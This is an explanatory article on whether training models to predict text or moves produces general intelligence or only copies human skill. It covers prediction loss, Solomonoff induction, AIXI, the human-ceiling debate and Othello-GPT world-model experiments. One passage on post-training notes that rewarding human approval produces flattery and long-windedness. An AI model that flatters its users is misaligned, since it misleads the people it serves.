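# Whether learning to predict text or the world produces general intelligence or only copies human skills

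## What next-token prediction is, and what the dispute is about

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The first stage of building one is next-token prediction. A neural network processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and at every point assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. The training procedure then adjusts the network slightly to make the actual next token more probable. To the extent that the network learns grammar, geography or arithmetic, it does so because they help it predict, not because anyone programs them in. Researchers train other systems in much the same way on video, games or physical motion.

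Some people think that a program trained to predict what humans write can only reproduce skills that humans have already recorded. Others think that predicting text very well requires knowledge of whatever produced it, and that this knowledge could go beyond what any of the writers had.

### The loss

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, either a word or part of one. For example, a model may read the name "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why some models miscount letters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with a vocabulary reduced to four words. After "So long and thanks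 for", the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

Training then compares these numbers with the token that actually came next. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one can think of the loss as surprise. A probability of 0.5 on the right token costs 1 bit. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, 0.1 costs 3.3 bits and 0.01 costs 6.6. In the textbook's example "all" costs 1.2 bits, and "that" would have cost 3.6. (Many programs use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

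Training averages the loss over a long sequence of tokens and shifts each of the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average. At each position the network receives the real preceding text, regardless of what it predicted earlier. To generate text with a trained model, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The objective is simple, but doing well at it takes a good deal of knowledge and skill. To predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", it helps to know some arithmetic. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Predicting the remaining lines reliably requires knowing how to do long multiplication, because few such problems appear word for word on the web.

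### Why the best prediction copies the mix

Suppose 70% of writers continue a certain sentence one way and 30% another way, and nothing earlier in the text separates the two groups. Let q be the probability that the model puts on the majority's continuation. Its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

The average loss is 1 bit at q = 0.5, 1.10 bits at q = 0.9 and 2.00 bits at q = 0.99. It is so high at q = 0.99 because, in 30% of cases, the model gave a probability of only 0.01 to the continuation that occurred. The loss is lowest when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 0.88 bits. For any number of continuations, the average loss equals the unpredictability of the writers' own mix plus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that is zero when the model's probabilities match the mix and positive otherwise.

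The formula does not take truth into account. If the 70% are making a mistake, the best prediction still gives the mistake a probability of 0.7, and a model that writes by sampling from its predictions will repeat it seven times in ten. This is why people worry about copying.

Real models show the effect. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 known defects from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code that came before each faulty line. They then compared the line each model wrote next with the faulty original and with the later repair. GPT-4 got 12.27% of these lines right, against 29.85% for ordinary code. Averaged over the models, 44.44% of the bugs they wrote were identical to the historical bug. The models are now old, and because the projects are public, the experiment can't separate a tendency to write that kind of bug from a memory of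 the specific file, though either would count as copying.

Still, matching a mix of texts is different from repeating them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that recited its stored training documents at random would fail at the prediction objective, because it would give no probability to the new sentences people write. A model that does well has to spread probability over plausible text that nobody has written yet, and some of that text will be false. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model (a model with no training beyond next-token prediction) to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was correct. The model didn't copy these errors from anyone, so "it only copies"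 is too simple.

### How context shifts the mix

The earlier text usually gives some clue about the writer, which the 70/30 example left out. Suppose half of the writers are specialists, 95% of whom choose the majority continuation, and 45% of the other half choose it. The overall mix is still 70/30. But a model that can tell from the earlier text which kind of writer it is dealing with will predict 0.95 for specialists and 0.45 for the others, and its average loss drops from 0.88 bits to 0.64. So the objective favours models that work out who is writing, and a user can shift the prediction by opening with words like "written by an expert".

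Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured a version of this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained a small model on documents preceded by their web addresses, then put different addresses in front of test questions. On a set of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% after the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Such labels hardly affected a model trained without the addresses, whose average across ten tests moved from 55.7% to 55.8%.

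Chess gives a much larger effect, and a cleaner one, since ratings measure the skill of the players and chess engines can grade the moves. Maia-2 is a network whose developers trained it to predict the moves of human players at a stated rating, blunders included. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, kept the board and the network fixed and changed only the rating label. With a label below 1200, Maia-2 picked the best move 14.4% of the time; with one between 1800 and 1999, it did so 89.4% of the time. The researchers had selected positions where the label matters, so the size of the gap is no guide to chess in general. They also found that simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, in the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy, whatever the label. When they retrained only the output layer, accuracy under the lowest labels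 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In these positions, at least, the novice-like blunders did not come from missing information. (The retrained layer learned from moves that Maia-2 already found under its highest label, so the experiment recovered skill and added none.)

A label in a prompt works only if the training data gave it a meaning. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess network that takes written instructions about style. Prompts such as "play like an 800 rated player" and "play badly on purpose" left its strength unchanged, which the paper attributes to the fact that no description in training had ever accompanied weak play. Prompts that spelled out bad habits did weaken it, and "move instantly without thinking and ignore every threat" lowered its rating from 1794 to 1605. The same problem arises when a prompt asks for superhuman work. The training text has many examples of work by strong experts,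 but work better than any human's appears only in fiction, if at all. People who argue about a human ceiling, the claim that a model trained to predict human output cannot exceed the humans who produced it, disagree about whether a predictor could respond usefully to a request for such work.

### Base models and post-training

Base models can respond strangely to questions. The journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for her article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. The model continued with invented political history, since a question on the web is often followed by something other than its answer. Piper admits that GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. Marks and colleagues note that a base model can serve as a rough assistant if the prompt looks like a conversation with a helpful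 one, because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. Jurafsky and Martin describe two parts. In the first, instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses. The loss is the same as before, so the model is still learning to predict text, but the text is better chosen. In the second, people mark which of two replies they prefer, and developers train the model to produce the preferred kind. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outcomes instead of training it to match recorded examples.

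Switching from prediction to reward changes which behaviour is best. If the 30% are right in the earlier example with two continuations, the prediction loss is still lowest when the model gives their answer a probability of 0.3, however long training lasts. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of the right answer, so the best policy always gives that answer, even though most writers got it wrong. The reward may come from a person, another model or a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model has to produce the right answer occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. If people are the judges, the reward follows their approval, which isn't the same as truth. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, lists flattery and long-windedness among the results.

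The move away from matching can be measured. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Afterwards, it was less well calibrated.

The strongest systems of 2026 have had both kinds of training, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* says that the scale of post-training increased substantially during 2025. "Just a next-token predictor" therefore describes only part of how developers trained them. The phrase is still true in that these systems output one token at a time, but that is little evidence of what they can do. Kalai and colleagues observe that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and that human speakers also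 produce one word at a time.

It is less clear how much of the ability comes from each stage. Piper credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour to the work done after pretraining. A reader replied under the article that nearly all the information is in the base model and that later training merely shifts the predictions. Marks and colleagues are closer to the reader's view. They argue that post-training mostly refines a character that the base model could already play, though Anthropic is unsure that this will hold as post-training gets longer. An early comparison also supports this view. According to The New Atlantis, the base version of GPT-4 scored 90% on a school economics exam and the post-trained version 77%, with little difference between the two across a wide set of tests. But in 2023 post-training mainly taught models how to behave, so the comparison doesn't carry over to later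 systems that have trained far longer on problems with checkable answers.

### What "general intelligence" means

Intelligence, the other half of the question, is just as hard to define. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) mentions that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, examined more than 70 definitions before settling on their own. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, only results matter, not how the agent acquired its abilities or what resources it uses. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they argue that adding limits on resources is superfluous or wrong.

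In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed nearly the opposite, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it had. A program that plays a thousand games well after a million rounds of each could rank high by Legg and Hutter's definition and low by Chollet's.

Many people who worry or hope about AI use "general intelligence" in a more practical sense, to mean a system that can do most of the cognitive work that people are paid for. A human ceiling would hardly matter under this definition, because a system that only matched competent professionals, by copying their work from end to end, would qualify. Under Chollet's definition, copied skills don't count as intelligence unless they make the next skill easier to learn. Under Legg and Hutter's, a large enough stock of copied skills could make an agent quite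 intelligent, but they would stop being enough in environments that no human had handled and written about. So the same system trained on prediction may be generally intelligent under one definition and not under another.

### The positions

The best-known advocate of the sceptical view is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who holds that language models work on "fossilized" human language and don't understand it because they lack a model of the world. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, rejects the idea that such models can't surpass humans, arguing that predicting text well enough means understanding the reality behind it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* similarly argues that much text records events in the world, and that predicting those events sets no clear limit on how capable the predictor may become.

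Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that prediction shaped the model but reveals little about what its thinking is like, much as evolution shaped human brains without making every thought about reproduction. Piper thinks post-training has already made it misleading to describe these systems as predictors. The New Atlantis essay still largely accepted that description for the models of 2024, but expected it to become less helpful as reinforcement learning played a larger part.

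Two further objections come from researchers who expect machines to become very intelligent through other methods. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that a system trained to imitate what people say has no goal of its own and doesn't learn from the consequences of its actions. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that text carries too little information about the physical world. He wants machines to learn by predicting what happens in video, in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel.

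## The perfect predictor in theory

A predictor with no limits on computation could consider every explanation of its data that a computer can express, work out what each one implies, and weigh them all before every prediction. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, described such a predictor in 1964. Nobody can build it, but it shows what prediction alone could achieve without those limits.

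### Solomonoff induction

Any text can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of this kind. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−n, where n is its length in bits. As data arrive, the predictor drops every program whose output disagrees with them. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the total weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next, divided by the total weight of all the remaining programs.

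Imagine that only three programs existed, with lengths made up for the example:

| Length | Output | Starting weight | Share after 010101 | Share after 0101011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 01 repeated forever | 1/8 | 79.5% | 0 |
| 5 bits | 0101011 repeated forever | 1/32 | 19.9% | 97.0% |
| 10 bits | 010101, then only 1s | 1/1024 | 0.6% | 3.0% |

All three programs fit the first six symbols. The 3-bit program outputs a 0 next and the other two output a 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 79.5%. If the seventh symbol is a 1, that rules out the 3-bit program, and the 5-bit program gets nearly all the weight. The 5-bit program outputs a 0 as the eighth symbol. If that symbol is also a 1, only the 10-bit program is left, and the predictor makes no further mistakes.

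*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the weights by counting. It treats all binary strings of the same long length as equally likely. A 3-bit program fixes the first three bits, so one string in eight begins with it, while one in 1,024 begins with a given 10-bit program. A program's weight is this fraction, which is also the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. The preference for simple explanations therefore follows from treating all strings alike.

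The scheme also covers random events. A program may predict probabilities instead of definite symbols, as a model of a fair coin would. The higher the probability it gave to what happened, the more of its weight it keeps.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the 10-bit program in the example was the true source. The predictor's loss was 2.3 bits at the seventh symbol, 5.0 at the eighth and zero everywhere else, for a total of 7.3 bits. Including every other possible program in the sum might have raised the total, but never above 10 bits. The true program has a weight of 1/1024 in the sum, so the predictor gives the whole string at least 1/1024 of the probability that the true program gives it, which adds at most 10 bits of loss. By the same reasoning, the predictor's total loss on data of any length exceeds any program's by at most that program's length in bits.

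Solomonoff proved a related result in 1978, which bounds the errors in the probabilities themselves. Let μ be the true source, ξ the predictor, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that generates the source, called its Kolmogorov complexity. At each step, take the difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ give to each possible symbol, square the differences and add them up. The expected total over all steps obeys

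Σₜ E Σₐ (μ(a | past) − ξ(a | past))² ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

The right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of steps. For a source of 1,000 bits it is about 693, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 at no more than about 69,300 steps, even if the data never end. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

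The theorem assumes that some program can generate the data, which Rathmanner and Hutter argue is true of every physical system we know of. It also assumes that the predictor always sees the real past. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and for any string, someone could design a machine on which its shortest description is a single bit. Rathmanner and Hutter rule out such machines by requiring a "natural" one, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of that. No program can compute the infinite sum exactly. A program can only approximate it from below, with no way to determine how large the remaining error is.

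For human text the bound is also very loose. The process that produced the web includes billions of people and a great deal of history, so its complexity must be enormous, and the theorem allows a correspondingly large number of early errors. Even the perfect predictor converges on the mix of what people write, including their mistakes, so its predictions are not guaranteed to be true.

### Prediction as compression

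The total loss in bits is also almost exactly the size of the smallest file the predictor can compress the data into. The method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the probability the model gave to the whole text. The file is a binary number that picks out this interval, and narrower intervals need more digits. A text with a probability of 1/1024 takes about 10 bits. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

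A model that predicts better also compresses better, and according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the quality of its predictions almost entirely determines how well it compresses. A compressor can also be used as a predictor, by treating a continuation as more probable the fewer bits it adds to the file. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used the compression program gzip this way to complete half-finished photographs, and got much noisier pictures than a language model did.

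The main experiment in "Language Modeling Is Compression" compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, reduced the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0% (the paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, a format designed for images, reduced them to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla compressed the data in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes and had only the bytes in each piece to learn the format from. Small networks trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images. The large model had evidently learned something about finding patterns in unfamiliar data, though its training text may have included a few encoded images.

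These figures leave out the size of the model. Once Delétang and colleagues counted it, Chinchilla's compressed images took up about 140 times as much space as the originals. Solomonoff's scheme always charges for the length of the program, and by that standard a huge network is a terrible hypothesis about one gigabyte of data. (One can instead charge for the training script plus the loss incurred while learning, which is kinder to large networks but very expensive to measure.)

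*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects more broadly that a low loss is necessary for Solomonoff-like induction but doesn't show that a model weighs programs by their length, since any good predictor has to exploit visible statistical regularities. For example, a statistical compressor finds no pattern in the digits of pi, but a short program can generate them. The AI researcher Tom Zahavy denies a separate claim, that scientific discovery is itself a kind of compression.

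### AIXI: adding a reward and a search

A predictor only gives probabilities. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* develops AIXI, which turns Solomonoff's predictor into an agent. At each step the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The hypotheses are now programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. They have the same weights as before, and a program drops out when its output doesn't match what has happened.

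AIXI then compares policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in the light of whatever the agent has observed. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−length of q) · R(π, q)

where q runs over the programs that fit the history, and R(π, q) is the total reward that π would collect in q up to some fixed horizon. AIXI takes the next action of the policy with the highest value.

Suppose two programs survive, one of 3 bits and one of 5, so their shares are 80% and 20%. In the 3-bit program, the left of two doors gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives nothing. In the 5-bit program, the left door gives nothing and the right door gives a reward of 10. The average reward is 0.8 for the left door and 2 for the right, so AIXI opens the right door, although it will probably find nothing there. A predictor with the same two programs would give an 80% chance that the left door has a reward,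 but it would have no reason to open either door.

This difference affects whether a system can exceed human skill. A perfect predictor of human chess games would know the rules and how people play, but it would still predict human moves, including blunders. Given a reward for winning and unlimited search over moves, a system with the same knowledge would play better than anyone in the game records, because it could calculate the best moves from the rules. AIXI, like Solomonoff induction, is impossible to run.

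### Is there a human ceiling?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on exact copying for a model that learns perfectly from a group of experts and then samples from its own predictions. If each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example, the model's average score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert on average.

The theorem no longer holds after a small change in how one uses the model. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A program that samples from the model also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always takes the model's most probable move finds it every time. Lowering the "temperature" setting concentrates probability on the most likely moves and has nearly the same effect.

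Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained networks on the written moves of human games, without a board or the rules, using only players up to a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A network trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed the best players it learned from. The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions and depended on the players making different mistakes. Where most people make the same mistake, the method makes play worse, because the most probable answer is then always the wrong one. So a predictor can exceed each of its sources by cancelling out their individual errors, but this gives no reason to expect it to go much further.

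In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever disputed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction might only match human performance. He said that one could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person existed. The insight would come from the data of regular people. Sutskever argued that to predict them well, the network must work out what thoughts and feelings produce their behaviour, and that it can then combine these traits in new ways, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

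The blog post *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever on the mystical powers of artificial neural nets* (2024) objects that the network has only a stream of tokens to work from. That objection isn't decisive, since Solomonoff's predictor has only a stream of symbols and still finds the source. The weak point in Sutskever's argument is the step from inferring what people are like to answering as someone better. The theorem covers strings that come from the true source, and the words of a person who never existed don't come from it. Given a prompt about a very wise person, a perfect predictor of the web would continue it as the web would, most likely with an ordinary author's idea of wisdom. Sutskever may still be right about real networks, which generalise in ways the theorem doesn't describe, but only experiments on how they extrapolate can support that claim.

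Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The web probably contains lists in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes have 1,000 binary digits each, a predictor that can't factor the product has a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on that line. One that can factor it has a loss of about one bit, because it doesn't know which prime comes first. Similarly, the results section of a paper reports what an experiment found, which may be more than any human could have foreseen. So a predictor's loss keeps falling as its ability rises past the human level.

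This argument answers the claim that a text predictor has no use for abilities that the people who wrote the text lacked, but it doesn't show that training will produce those abilities. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers, and a fast method may not exist, however strong the incentive to find one. Text that requires such abilities is also a tiny part of the web, so a network with limited capacity can reduce its loss more by using that capacity on other text. A review printed under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* adds that the title is about what GPTs are, while the argument concerns only their task. Yudkowsky had claimed that this task is harder than being human, and in a later comment he agreed with a modest reading of the claim, that perfect prediction requires more than humans can do. The commenter who proposed this reading noted that the same is true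 of doing practically any task perfectly, including playing chess and computing the digits of pi.

The benefit of better prediction also depends on what determines the next token. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that knows someone well enough to give a 20% chance to the next nonsense word they will make up. That would take remarkable insight, but the mind's written predictions would be nonsense. Predicting a person better gives a better impersonation, but when the next token depends on arithmetic or on events in the world, better prediction gives better answers, which a user can get by asking in the right format.

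Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday, gives an example of the second kind, which he credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case notes on patients with a new disease they don't understand. They record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and, later, that he developed a fever. Predicting the word "fever" takes a theory of the disease, which the doctors didn't need in order to write it down. Suppose half of the coughing patients develop a fever, and they are exactly those who had handled bats. A predictor that knows only the overall rate has a loss of 1 bit per patient. One that has found the connection with bats has a loss of almost zero, even if no doctor ever noticed the connection.

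This is the best of the arguments against a ceiling, because the new knowledge is in the records and finding it lowers the loss. It depends on the doctors having written down the bats. Reeves also says that the predictor could learn which medicine will help, but this doesn't follow from predicting the notes well. If the doctors gave a drug only to the sickest patients, the notes would show many deaths after the drug, whether it helped or harmed. A program in which the drug works and another in which it doesn't could predict the notes equally well, much as the three programs in the earlier example matched on their first six symbols. The two programs would make different predictions about what happens when doctors give the drug to everyone. More notes of the same kind wouldn't show which program is right, but a trial would.

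### What a low average loss can hide

Real models only approximate the perfect predictor, and an approximation that is close on average can still be far off in particular environments. Li and Teng (2026) prove this in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They start with an ideal predictor of 0s and 1s and an opening string that occurs in one sequence in a million, then change the predictor so that it guesses at random for the 10,000 symbols after that opening. This adds at most 1 bit of loss per symbol in one sequence out of a million, so the average loss over a whole sequence rises by at most 0.01 bits, which no ordinary benchmark would detect. But in an environment that always starts with this opening and then follows a fixed pattern, the altered predictor accumulates a squared error of 5,000. If the environment has a complexity of 20 bits, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at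 most about 14.

If a model's expected loss is within η bits of the ideal, its extra squared error averaged over all environments is at most about 0.7η. In a single environment with weight w, however, the extra error can be of the order of η/w. Li and Teng show that such bad cases are possible, but not that trained networks have many of them. Still, unsolved scientific problems are among the rarest topics in human text, so a model could do very badly on one with almost no effect on its loss.

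If developers give a neglected family of tasks 1% of the training data, the possible extra error in the example falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 10. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried a version of this idea by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs, to bring the networks closer to Solomonoff induction. They report that such data can teach a network general prediction strategies.

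### Why a general agent needs a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines the reverse question, whether an agent that can meet a wide range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't need one, because it can react to the world directly instead of representing it.

Their environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can see which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then recover each transition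 probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and 0.0105 when it can handle 5,001.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both be met. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent will pull it 100 times and must first choose its goal, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the second goal when k is 10 and the first when k is 60. It switches when k is about 30, so an observer can estimate the probability from its choices without looking inside it.

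Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The original proof covers only environments the agent can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to hidden states, randomness and less general agents.

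The result depends on goals that span many steps, because an agent that cares only about the next state can act optimally even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

The theorem shows that a competent agent must have a world model, but an agent can have an accurate model and still plan badly. The predictor in the example of the two doors contained all of AIXI's knowledge but opened neither door. So if researchers find a world model inside a language model, the language model has something a general agent would need, but it may still lack the goals or the search to use it. The theorem doesn't show how an agent could acquire a world model, or whether predicting text is enough. It does imply that an agent can't reliably reach distant goals in a domain whose workings it hasn't learned. Richens and colleagues conclude that, where no one can learn an accurate model beforehand,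 agents will have to do some of their learning by acting in the world, where they can learn only as fast as events unfold.

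## Networks trained on Othello moves and taxi routes

The theorem about competent agents leaves open whether predicting sequences is enough to produce a world model. Board games are a good test because researchers can calculate the board's true state after every move and compare it with what a network has stored.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the board from a list of moves means following the whole game.

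In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on such lists. It had 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicated that A4 is next to A5, or that there was a board. One copy of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 140,000 championship games. The random games contained no strategy, so the first copy could learn only which moves are legal.

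On new games, the top prediction of the copy trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was only 0.02%.

### Reading the board and editing it

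At each layer, the network turns the moves so far into a list of 512 numbers, its activations. For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from these activations whether the square was empty, black or white, using the true board for the correct answers. At the best layer, the probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% for an untrained network.

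These probes had a hidden layer, so they could do some calculation themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. Probes with the same capacity did much worse on the untrained network, which is evidence against this. But even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it.

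Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. To change a white disc on E6 to black, for example, they ran the network on the game, stopped partway through the layers, and shifted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They then let the network continue, repeating the edit at each later layer because those layers partly restored the original color. Changing the disc's color changes which moves are legal, so they could compare the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

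Judged by the altered board, the edit reduced the network's average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 test positions. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game can reach the altered board, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is stronger evidence than the probe. The list of moves stayed the same, but changing the internal board changed the predicted moves to fit it. If the probe had computed the board itself, or if the network stored the board without using it, changing the activations would not have had such a precise effect. The unreachable boards also make copying an unlikely explanation, since no game in the training data contained them.

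### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, but the error rate never fell below 20%. They concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. A linear probe for black and white was right about 75% of the time, but one for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent was right on 99.6% of squares. This makes sense, because the rules are the same for both players, and a network that sorts discs into "mine" and "yours" needs to learn them only once. Working out a disc's colour then requires combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted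 sum can't do.

Editing also became much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. A probe this simple can do little to work out the board by itself, which mostly resolves the concern about the original experiment.

Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score means little unless it is compared with how well simple features of the input predict the same thing. Probing an untrained network gives a rough estimate of that baseline. In the original experiments, linear probes for black and white classified about 80% of squares correctly on the trained network and about 73% on the untrained one.

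### One procedure or many local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the network works out the board using many separate rules, each about a small part of it, whereas a programmer would probably replay the game one move at a time. One rule is roughly "if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

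The same seems to be true of choosing legal moves. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, and found that the neurons for the trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

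The network doesn't always need the full board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, it often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing its internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, so the network appears to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out that the network also has a single compact procedure alongside the rules. Commenters on the post doubted that the contrast between the two is as sharp as it sounds. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has only 8 layers, so it can't work out the board after each move and use the result to work out the next. Many local rules running in parallel may be close to the best it can do. One commenter pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series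 of local checks.

Local rules are compatible with a world model, since they compute the board. But they may make the model less reliable, because rules that are each right most of the time can fail in unusual combinations. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the original network gives to all illegal moves. The total grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. A program that sampled moves from the network would therefore break the rules late in the game far more often than 0.01% suggests, because that figure counts only the top prediction.

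### Other networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. After the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2 million games, models trained from scratch made illegal predictions 8% to 16% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, about 3% to 6% of the answers contained an illegal move, even after the full set.

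Yuan and Søgaard also found that a simple mapping could align the internal states of different models with up to 99% accuracy, which they consider better evidence for a world model than the probes. But networks could also agree because they learned the same shortcuts, so the edits remain more convincing.

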